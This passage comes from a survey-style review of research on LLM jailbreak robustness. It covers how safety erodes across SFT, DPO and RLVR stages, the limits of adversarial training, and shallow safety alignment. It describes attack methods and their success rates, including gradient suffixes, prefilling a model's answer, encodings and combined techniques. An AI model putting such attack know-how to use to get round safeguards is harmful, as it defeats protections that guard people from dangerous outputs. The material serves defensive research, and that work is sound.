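| RLVR | 90% | 79% | 54% | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

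All three attacks were least effective after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DPO caused most of the later loss of robustness to refinement and the gradient-based attack, while RLVR caused most of the loss to the template attack. The final model was still more robust than the base model, but the template attack needed only about half as much computation to reach 50% risk as it did on the SFT checkpoint. SFT was also the most robust stage on a second test set, JailbreakBench, although the two sets share some requests.

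*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a smaller decline. The 8B model's average over six safety tests, where higher is better, was 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. The 70B model went from 94.4 to 89.0 to 88.3. The 405B model fell from 87.7 to 85.5 after DPO, then rose to 86.7 after RLVR, so the last stage doesn't always lower the safety average. A developer looking only at overall performance would have seen progress, because the 8B model's average across all its tests rose from 60.6 to 65.1.

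A lack of safety prompts can't fully explain the decline, because the preference data included them, although the RLVR data covered only mathematics and following precise instructions. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfits to a fixed set of comparisons containing few attacks, and that all-or-nothing rewards for correct answers displace careful refusals. They did not test either explanation.

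When preference training or reinforcement learning lowers robustness, the training data is probably more responsible than the algorithm. In the DPO experiments by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, training on comparisons built from successful jailbreaks lowered the ASR. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that DPO gave stronger resistance to jailbreaks than several ways of steering a model's internal activity, and that it kept improving as the training set grew. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found almost no change in harmfulness after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while supervised fine-tuning increased it significantly.

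The open model family OLMo 3 shows a similar but less consistent pattern. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured the rate of unsafe answers at twelve checkpoints of the 7B model, including one branch for ordinary chat and one for step-by-step reasoning. DPO raised the rate in both branches. On one of the two test sets, reinforcement learning then lowered it, and the final reasoning model had a lower rate (7.6%) than its SFT checkpoint (8.9%). The chat model's rate rose from 3.0% after SFT to 3.9% at the end on the same test set, and from 4.8% to 9.8% on the other.

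A good score after supervised fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a good score after DPO. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one trained on safety material near the end of pretraining and the other on ordinary web text. Both then went through the same later training. The version with safety material refused less after supervised fine-tuning but lost its refusals more slowly during DPO. It ended up refusing more, so a developer choosing by refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning would have picked the worse final model.

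### Safety training that helps against some attacks and hurts against others

The decline in Tulu 3 came from training with many aims. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning aimed specifically at safety. They compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, the version that Alibaba trained with the mixed reward.

| Attack | ASR, Qwen3-4B | ASR, SafeRL | TFLOPs to 50% risk, Qwen3-4B | TFLOPs to 50% risk, SafeRL |
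|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Refinement | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradient | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |

Safety training made the refinement attack clearly harder and the template attack slightly harder, but it nearly doubled the success rate of the gradient-based attack. Results on JailbreakBench were similar, with gradient-based success rising from 28% to 63%, except that the template attack worked about as often after training (84%) as before (83%). A developer who tested only with refinement would have reported that training succeeded, and one who tested only with templates might have concluded that it had reached a plateau.

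The benefit also varied by topic. Under the template attack, SafeRL became harder to break on harassment but easier on cybercrime, measured by risk gained per unit of computation. Reaching 50% risk took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the gradient result to a mismatch between SafeRL's training prompts, which were in natural language, and the strange strings that the gradient-based attack finds. This would explain why the training didn't help, but not why it made the model so much worse. The penalty for refusals may be part of the reason. It taught the model to engage safely with harmful requests rather than decline them, which may have made it easier for the attack to get the model to begin its response by complying. This is a guess, and testing it would require a version trained without the penalty.

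All of these models have only 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models. The limit of ten queries is also low, particularly for a gradient search. "Not reached" means only that the attack hadn't succeeded on half of the requests within ten queries, and a higher limit could change the order of two models.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the only judge of whether an attack succeeded. It was given the attacker's latest prompt rather than the original request, and in refinement attacks the rewritten prompt can drift away from the original goal. In one example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, the prompt had become a question about sharing open-source software, but the judge still counted the answer as harmful. The refinement figures are therefore probably too high. However, SFT is also the most robust Tulu 3 stage under the template and gradient-based attacks, which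 keep the original request.

### Erosion from harmless training

Robustness can fall even when later training is unrelated to safety. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on four harmless subjects: school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They compared six training objectives and varied the amount of training from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens, then attacked the models using five fixed ways of disguising harmful requests.

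Up to about 50,000 tokens, the objective made little difference to the ASR. Between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, the models drifted apart. In the main experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and school mathematics, ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO showed the steepest rise in ASR. Two alternatives did better at 800,000 tokens:

- **Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)** combines supervised fine-tuning with a comparison between a better and a worse answer. It had an ASR of 8.7%, but the model solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems.
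- **Inoculation prompting** adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some of the training prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to the request. It had an ASR of 9.3% and solved 73.5%.

The evidence that the objective matters is weaker than these figures suggest. Averaged over all five attacks and all amounts of training, the six objectives had ASRs between 6.8% and 11.5% on mathematics, and supervised fine-tuning was second best at 8.5%. On the other three subjects, every average fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly ±2 points. Averaging over amounts of training may hide differences that emerge later in training, but the clearest difference comes from one attack on one subject. The comparison also favours ORPO somewhat, because the training data for ORPO and DPO included unsafe answers marked as worse, while the data for ordinary supervised fine-tuning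 did not.

Vennemeyer and colleagues make a stronger case that the amount of training matters. A reassuring result after a short fine-tuning run can be a poor guide to robustness after a run ten times as long. Robustness gained from preference training can also be fragile. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, DPO's attack success rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points after harmless fine-tuning, the largest increase of any method tested, though it remained the lowest overall.

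Some of the damage may come from particular examples that a developer can remove. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that four small models had a lower ASR when trained on SafeTulu, a filtered dataset, than when trained on the unfiltered data, and that their general ability was similar.

Testing only the final checkpoint can mislead a developer who is deciding whether to add more refusal training. Suppose an extra batch of refusal examples lowers the ASR after supervised fine-tuning from 50% to 42%, but DPO then raises it to 75% with or without the extra batch. Because the final scores are identical, refusal training appears to have stopped helping, even though it was still lowering the ASR before DPO erased the gain. Running the same attacks after every stage would reveal this. The developer could then change the preference data or add safety examples to the later stages instead of giving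 up on refusal training.

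## Adversarial training: how far repeated rounds go

A model learns less from a fixed set of safety examples as it masters them. Adversarial training avoids this by attacking the model again after each round, so each new batch contains examples the current model gets wrong. Later rounds can still help less, because the attack may stop finding mistakes or keep finding the same kind.

### The objective and the loop

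The goal is a model that makes few mistakes even when an attacker picks the worst input available. For image classifiers, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write it as

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, xᵢ is a training input and yᵢ is its correct answer. The attacker picks the change δ from the permitted set Δ that maximizes the loss ℓ. The developer then looks for the parameters that minimize this worst-case loss.

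For an image, Δ might contain all sufficiently small changes to the pixels. For a language model, it might contain every string of ten tokens an attacker could add to the end of a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 such strings, so developers can't find the worst one and instead use the worst one that an attack finds. A weak attack therefore makes the training loss look better than it should.

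In practice, adversarial training is a loop:

1. Attack the current model on a random subset of the training data.
2. Add the attacked examples to a pool.
3. Train the model on a mixture of examples from the pool and clean data.
4. Save a checkpoint.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new model.

The clean data helps the model keep its ordinary abilities, and the pool keeps older attacks in the training mix. The developer can later run the same attack against the checkpoint from each round to see how robustness changed.

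Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked examples to the pool each round and trained on 1,000 examples, of which at most 800 came from the pool. The first round therefore used 200 attacked and 800 clean examples, and from the fourth round on the proportions were reversed. Their pool also included attacks that had failed, but they sampled more often from recent examples and from those with a high loss. (Recipes for chat models often keep only the successes.)

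They also made the attack stronger as training went on, from 8 search steps to 64. The model soon became robust enough that an attack of fixed strength hardly ever succeeded. A developer who never strengthens the attack could wrongly conclude that further training can't make the model more robust.

### Falling success rates in classifiers

Howe and colleagues ran this loop on two families of language models: Pythia, with ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion. They turned the models into classifiers by replacing the output layer. The six tasks were to spot spam, judge whether a film review was positive, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two conversations, check whether two passwords matched, and say which of two words was longer. An attack succeeded if it changed an answer the model had got right, so the experiment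 needed no judge.

The main attack was a white-box method that used gradients to find ten tokens to add to the end of the text. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut its success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean data usually held steady or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given ASR but more computation overall, because each round uses more on a larger model. Much of their advantage came from being more robust before adversarial training began. Where large models started out more robust, they stayed more robust, but training didn't widen the gap.

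An earlier report on the same project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, suggested that small models reach a limit. FAR.AI trained Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters for 30 rounds, and the attack success rate seemed to level off at a different value for each size. FAR.AI also warned that small models might catch up if they were trained with as much computation as large ones. In the later study, the smallest models trained for up to 60 rounds against an attack that was strengthened along the way, and the attack success rate fell below 5% for all sizes. The training setup probably caused the earlier plateaus.

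An ASR below 5% holds only for a particular attack budget. Both before and after adversarial training, the ASR rose smoothly as the attacker spent more computation C, roughly along the line

log₁₀(ASR ÷ (1 − ASR)) = a · log₁₀(C) + b

When the ASR is small, this relationship is close to a power law, ASR ≈ 10^b · C^a. Adversarial training lowered the curve, but the attacker could still raise the ASR by increasing C.

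### Who gains more from extra computation

Howe and colleagues plotted the computation used for adversarial training against the computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% ASR. Both axes are logarithmic, so the slope shows how fast the attacker's computation must grow relative to the defender's to maintain that ASR. With a slope of 1, the attacker must double its computation whenever the defender does.

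On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender uses four times as much compute for training, the attacker needs only twice as much (4^0.5 = 2) to hold the ASR at 2%. If both sides use four times as much, the attacker has more than it needs to hold the ASR at 2%, so the ASR rises.

A slope between 0 and 1 is not a plateau, because more training still increases the compute needed to attack the model. On a plateau, the slope would be 0. The slope compares growth rates, so it doesn't show which side uses more compute in total. The plot compares the compute for all of training, which the defender does once, with the compute for attacking a single input.

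The argument that defenders could gain the advantage depends on model size. The lines for larger models are higher and further to the left, so attackers need more compute for a given amount of adversarial training. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. But this is an extrapolation from models of at most 12 billion parameters, and size made less difference among the Qwen2.5 models than among the Pythia models. The slope was also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

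### The answer depends on the attack

The most useful results for judging a plateau come from tests in which Howe and colleagues trained against one attack and tested with another.

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, end of prompt | Same search with twice as many steps | Robustness carried over at every size |
| Gradient search, end of prompt | A weaker search method, end of prompt | Robustness carried over at every size and was still improving |
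| Gradient search, end of prompt | Gradient search, 90% of the way through the text | Larger models kept most of their robustness; smaller ones improved slowly or levelled off |
| Gradient search, end of prompt | Gradient search, start of prompt | No size improved reliably |
| Random tokens, end of prompt | Gradient search, end of prompt | Small models went from above 95% ASR to below 75%; larger ones gained less |

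The first four rows describe the same kind of training. Depending on the test, a developer could have concluded that training was still working, that it had reached a plateau in small models, or that it had barely helped. (The test at the start of the prompt was expensive, so it rests on a single training run.)

One possible explanation is that the models learned to ignore odd text at the end of a prompt. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* suggests a rule like this, which would help against any attack that adds text at the end but do little against one that adds it at the start.

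The last row reverses an earlier finding from *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, where only the larger models gained from training on random tokens. That test used a 10-step gradient search, while the later test used 128 steps. The training recipes also differed, but the difference in attack strength alone may have changed which models seemed to benefit.

Adversarial training on jailbreaks shows a similar pattern. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) trained models against added strings of one length and attacked them with strings of another. When training and testing used the same attack method, the ASR rose with the ratio √(test length) ÷ (training length), so doubling the training length should give similar protection against strings four times as long. With some other attack methods, this relationship did not hold for most models,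 but training on longer strings still lowered the ASR of every attack tested.

### When more training makes robustness worse

Earlier work on image classifiers showed that robustness can worsen as training continues. Rice and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and measured its errors on attacked images it had not seen in training. The error rate fell to 43.2% partway through the run, then climbed to 51.4% by the end. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. They called this rise in error robust overfitting, because the loss on attacked *training* images kept falling.

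The finding was surprising because ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving on unseen data, or at least don't get much worse, so developers tended to train for as long as they could. The best remedy was also the simplest. Keeping the checkpoint that did best under attack made the standard method as good as TRADES, a newer and more complicated one (43.2% error against 43.4%). Other common remedies for overfitting did no better when the models trained to the end. (Later work on image classifiers also predicts a limit that scale alone won't remove.)

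Howe and colleagues did not report a similar decline, but they trained for much less time. Their longest gradient-search runs used 60 rounds of 1,000 examples, equivalent to three passes through a 20,000-example dataset, while the CIFAR-10 classifier peaked after about 100 passes. Robust overfitting might therefore appear in language models that train for longer, and a developer who compares only the first and last checkpoints could miss the peak.

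### Round-by-round results for chat models

Results from classifiers only partly apply to chat models. A chat model can partly comply with a request, whereas a spam filter has one right answer for each email. Attackers can also reword or translate a request instead of adding strange text to it. Howe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 chat models and found the larger ones harder to break, but did not adversarially train them. Their adversarial training results apply most directly to the classifiers that developers use as filters.

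*CHASE* gives some of the clearest results by round. It alternates between training an attacking model and training a Llama-3.1-8B chat model. The attacker is rewarded when its rewritten requests get harmful answers, and it has to learn how to disguise them without ready-made examples. The chat model then trains on the rewrites that worked. The test used five other attack families and scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a convincing and specific harmful answer). The table averages the scores over two sets of 100 requests.

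| Attack family | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement (PAIR) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Branching refinement (TAP) | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

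The mean score fell by 0.21, then 0.11, then 0.05, which *CHASE* describes as convergence. But the score for PAIR fell by 0.16 in each of the first two rounds and by 0.10 in the third, so improvement against that attack had only begun to slow. The translation score rose a little in the first round and then hardly moved. Three rounds are too few to tell where any of these scores would settle.

The choice of measure also affects whether the chat model appears to be getting weaker. Over the three rounds, the attacker's own ASR rose from 51% to 62% to 76%, which alone would suggest a weaker model. But the average quality score of the attacker's results fell from 0.47 to 0.24 to 0.22, because more of the answers it obtained were vague or unconvincing. The attacker and the chat model both changed in every round, so neither trend measures the chat model alone.

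Testing only on a fixed set of PAIR prompts would also have made the model look more robust than it was. After the first round, the ASR on ready-made PAIR prompts from JailbreakBench was 0%, but when PAIR could adapt to the model on the same benchmark, the model refused only 11% of the time, the same as before training.

In a separate run, *CHASE* trained the chat model on PAIR prompts instead of its own attacker's rewrites. The PAIR score fell by between 72% and 87%, but the persuasion score barely changed on one set of requests and fell by only 8% on the other.

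The first round already made the model noticeably less helpful. It answered all 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but only 44% of 250 harmless prompts written to look unsafe. It refused most of those involving fiction or games, a framing the attacker often used. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. If later rounds make it even less helpful, a developer may have good reason to stop before robustness levels off.

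The side effects don't have to be this large. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, and rewarded the defender more for a safe, useful answer than for a plain refusal. After ten rounds, Qwen3-14B's attack success rate had fallen, with some rises along the way, from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench. The model's scores on reasoning tests hardly changed.

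However, those benchmarks use fixed prompts, while the attacker in the loop became much stronger. The 14B attacker's success rate against an untrained Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 68% over 16 rounds. Tan and colleagues also tested the attacker only against fixed models. They would have needed to test the latest attacker against the latest defender to learn how far the defender had kept up.

The most common types of attack can also change between rounds. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) started with a model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks. Their first attacker broke it on 73% of requests, and the final defender reduced the attacker's success rate to 7%. Fiction and role-play made up about a quarter of the successful attacks in the first round but less than 5% in the second, when technical language and hypothetical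 questions became the most common types. To limit forgetting, they retrained the original model on the collected attacks in each round instead of continuing from the previous defender.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, built an adaptive attacker that combines several techniques and adds new ones over time. It succeeded more than 92% of the time against the defenders that Wang and colleagues had released, compared with 7% for the attacker used in training. The tests used different requests and budgets, so the gap doesn't measure a decline in robustness. Still, the result shows that a low success rate for the training attacker is weak evidence of robustness to other attackers.

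*EvoDefense* (2026) reports a flatter curve for an adaptive defence built around a black-box model. The second round brought the largest gain for most models, and the attack success rate (ASR) levelled off or fluctuated after two to five rounds. For one Qwen model, the ASR under one attack was 4.4% after both the first and second rounds and 6.6% after the fifth. At rates this low, the curve could be flat because the test cannot measure further improvement.

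### When the attacker is the weak part

In adversarial training, the attacker can cause a plateau in measured robustness as easily as the model under attack can. Some methods use a single model for both roles, which avoids having to keep two models synchronized. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained models this way and cut the attack success rate against chat models by up to 95%. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

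*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues for using separate models as attacker and defender. When the two share parameters, training the defender to refuse can also make the attacker weaker or less varied, and the attacker may even refuse to write attacks. The attacker's success rate would then fall without the defender becoming more robust. Testing each checkpoint against attackers not used in the training loop would help show whether a fall in success rate comes from a stronger defender or a weaker attacker.

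Latent adversarial training saves computation in another way. It imitates a successful jailbreak by changing the model's internal activations directly, without searching for a prompt, and trains the model to behave safely anyway. In the min-max formula, δ is then a change to the activations rather than the prompt. Howe and colleagues suggest that methods like this that need less computation could shift the balance towards the defender.

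*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that these simulated failures cover too narrow a range of behaviour. The attacker built by Wang and colleagues succeeded on 57% of requests against a model trained with this method, even though the attacker had been trained against a different model. This is some evidence that gaps remain.

### Which attacks are worth training on

A developer who can train on only a few attacks might choose the ones that succeed most often. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, tested this choice with ten types of attack on Llama-3-8B. For each type, they measured the attack success rate (ASR) on the undefended model, then built a defence from examples of that type and measured how well it worked.

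The ranking of attacks by success rate had a correlation of only 0.215 with their ranking by usefulness, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Role-play attacks never succeeded against the undefended model but ranked second in usefulness. Optimised strings had the highest success rate, at 62%, but ranked seventh in usefulness.

This is weaker evidence about training than it first appears, because the defence put the examples in the model's prompt as demonstrations instead of fine-tuning the model on them. The ranking also makes small differences look large. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most useful attack scored 0.904 and the seventh 0.846. With only ten attack types, the true relationship could be anywhere from absent to fairly strong.

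Part of an attack's value depends on what else is in the training set. Zhou and colleagues capture this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. If v(S) is the quality of a defence built from a set of attacks S, the value of attack i is

φᵢ = average of [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ] over every order in which the attacks could join

Suppose either of two attacks would improve the defence by 0.5 on its own, but both together would improve it by only 0.6 because they expose nearly the same weakness. Whichever is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes 0.1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.3, the average of the two. A developer who judged them separately would expect the pair to add 1.0.

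In a test that did involve fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues adversarially trained Qwen2.5-7B on different combinations of attacks. A small predictor trained on 150 of the results estimated the value of other combinations with a correlation of about 0.91. The value of a combination therefore seems predictable, though predicting it took many training runs. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether ASR alone would have predicted it.

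Choosing attacks by ASR gave mixed results in another prompt-based test, on Ministral-3-8B. With two attacks, the pair with the highest ASRs scored 0.57, below the average of 0.62 for five random choices. The best pair found scored 0.85. With four attacks, the set chosen by ASR scored 0.86, compared with a random average of 0.53 and 0.94 for the best set found.

Overlap between attacks can flatten a training curve even when each attack worked well against the original model. If a new round mostly adds attacks that expose weaknesses the pool already covers, the model has little new to learn. Before concluding that the model has reached its limit, a developer could replace part of the pool with a different attack family, even one with a lower attack success rate.

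## Why fine-tuning might reach a real limit

Training on a more varied pool of attacks can make robustness improve again after it has stalled, but fine-tuning may have limits that a larger pool won't remove. Refusal training may mostly change the start of an answer, and a model's abilities may extend to inputs that its safety training never covered. There is also a mathematical argument that if training makes a behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, some prompt can always bring it back.

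### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it. If x is a harmful request and h is a harmful answer whose first token is h₁, the probability of the whole answer is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it begins one multiplied by the probability that it then finishes. Safety fine-tuning can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. If a model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and then finishes with probability 0.9, it gives the harmful answer 0.09% of the time. Another round of training that cuts the first probability to 0.0001 and leaves the second unchanged would make the model look ten times safer, but an attacker who can supply the first token would still succeed 90% of the time.

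Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, named this problem shallow safety alignment and measured it in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They took 330 harmful instructions, generated harmful answers with a jailbroken model, and fed those answers token by token to each base model and its safety-trained version. At every position they compared the two models' predictions for the next token using the KL divergence:

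D = sum over tokens of p_trained × log(p_trained ÷ p_base)

D is 0 when the safety-trained model and the base model make identical predictions, and it grows as their predictions differ. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

A second experiment showed why training might have only this effect. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced its answers to begin with one of five short refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal usually continues, so fine-tuning only had to make them start one.

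Ordinary safety data rarely teaches a model more than this shortcut, because people don't naturally write answers that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward applies to answers the model writes itself. A model that has learned to refuse almost never writes a harmful opening, so training has few to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training pushes a token up with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The later tokens of a refusal have a high p because even the base model can predict them. They prove that supervised fine-tuning and DPO therefore leave later positions close to the base model. However, the proof assumes that p is nearly 1, while the probabilities they measured were closer to 0.5, where the push is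 still half its maximum. The proof also requires smaller training steps as the number of steps grows, so it doesn't rule out that much longer training would change the later positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers the related explanation that early tokens receive training signal from many parts of the loss because they influence every later prediction.

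Shallow alignment may also help explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a modified objective that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens of its responses, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The chat version of Gemma barely lost robustness under the same ordinary fine-tuning, so the effect differs between models.

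### Teaching a model to recover

If shallow alignment causes a plateau, training on later positions in the response should still help after training on ordinary refusals has stopped helping. Qi and colleagues built recovery examples, in which a harmful request is followed by the start of a harmful answer and then a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests and varied the length of the harmful start up to 100 tokens, leaving it out half the time. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples and on harmless instructions.

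| Attack | Test set | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Gradient-based search | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Gradient-based search | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer. Recovery training stopped nearly all such attacks at these prefill lengths, with little loss in general quality. The gradient-based attack also works by making a compliant opening likely, but on HEx-PHI it still succeeded half as often as it did before the training, so shallow alignment is probably only part of the reason it works.

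Qi and colleagues did not check whether 256 more ordinary refusals would have done as well. Lyu and colleagues ran that comparison, using the same starting model and safety data. They trained one version on ordinary refusals and another on recovery from a harmful opening. For a third version, they tried inserting a harmful passage at 32 random points in a refusal, picked the point where the model most favoured continuing the harmful text, and trained the model to return to refusing. The table gives the ASR for tests with 25 or 100 tokens of harmful text.

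| Further training | Opening, 25 | Opening, 100 | Mid-refusal, 25 | Mid-refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from any point | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The mid-refusal attack already succeeded more than 75% of the time before any of this training, so the ordinary refusals made no visible difference. This comes close to directly demonstrating a true plateau, because more training of the same kind didn't help, but training on the same harmful requests with the same sort of refusal loss did help once the refusals started in different places.

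The new training has limits too. A model that had learned to recover from harmful openings was about five times as vulnerable to a 25-token passage in the middle of a refusal. The third version also became more resistant to several ordinary jailbreaks, and the success rate of the gradient-based attack fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. However, Lyu and colleagues did not run those attacks on the version trained with ordinary refusals.

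Recovery also fades as the harmful text gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, gave models 500 tokens of a harmful answer to continue. Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four test sets, and a version with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time. (They searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases, which could miss a safe answer in other words.)

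The models seem to already have the information they need to avoid this failure. Partway through an answer, Zhang and colleagues reinserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the model's internal activations there. A simple classifier could use those activations to tell harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Training had not taught the models to use this information to refuse partway through an answer, but further training might. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to assess the request before it decides whether to answer. The changes from safety training then spread over the whole assessment rather than concentrating in the first few tokens.

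Recent large models can still have the same weakness. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters anyone can download. Moonshot says the model rivals top American models at coding, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Less than three weeks later, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported the results of FAR.AI's tests, which asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests. When the testers began its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

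A developer who tested Kimi only with direct requests would have almost no room to measure further improvement. The prefilling result fits shallow alignment, but it comes from one finished model, so it can't show how Kimi would respond to more refusal training or to recovery training. The attack also requires control over the start of the answer. A company can deny users that control when it runs the model on its own servers, but not once they have downloaded the parameters.

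### Abilities that safety training did not cover

Many jailbreaks change only the request. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for these, called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be an unlikely continuation. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. An attack that told the model to follow rules excluding the usual refusals succeeded on 25% of the requests, and a control that reversed the rules succeeded on none. The sample is small, but the control suggests that the attack's success depended on the content of the rules.

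Adding more refusal examples may not remove this conflict, because the model is still trained on the other objectives. RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, which protects the model's general abilities but also limits how far safety training can move it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest average reward that any method can reach for a given divergence. In the paper's experiments, including one on safety, sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one comes close to this limit.

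A training run that had reached this limit could not raise its average reward without moving further from the starting model. That would be a true plateau under a fixed penalty, though the developer could loosen the penalty at some risk to the model's other abilities. The limit applies to average reward, which can stay the same while the model's worst answers under attack get better or worse.

Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow requests in a form that none of its refusal examples used. Wei and colleagues tested this by disguising requests with a common text encoding. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually failed to understand them. A more capable model can therefore be less robust than its predecessor,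 even if its safety data is equally good.

Training against one attack family may leave the others untouched. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, and the model resisted every role-play attack in the study, even refusing a harmless request in the same framing. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked. Combinations of simple techniques were the most effective, succeeding on up to 84% of requests. A developer who trained against 28 techniques separately would still face 378 possible pairs and 3,276 possible sets of three. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses such combined attacks to test whether a model that resists each technique alone also resists them together, and reports support for mismatched generalisation.

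Wei and colleagues could not see the training data of the closed models they tested, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect. Mismatched generalisation implies a less permanent limit than competing objectives. The WildJailbreak experiments showed that ASR can stay high after refusal training on plain requests, then fall sharply when disguised requests are added. If coverage is the problem, robustness should level off on one kind of data, improve when a new kind is added, and perhaps fall again when the model gains a new ability. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't read an encoding can't detect a harmful request written in it.

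### The argument that some prompt always works

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument. They describe a model's output distribution P as a mixture:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

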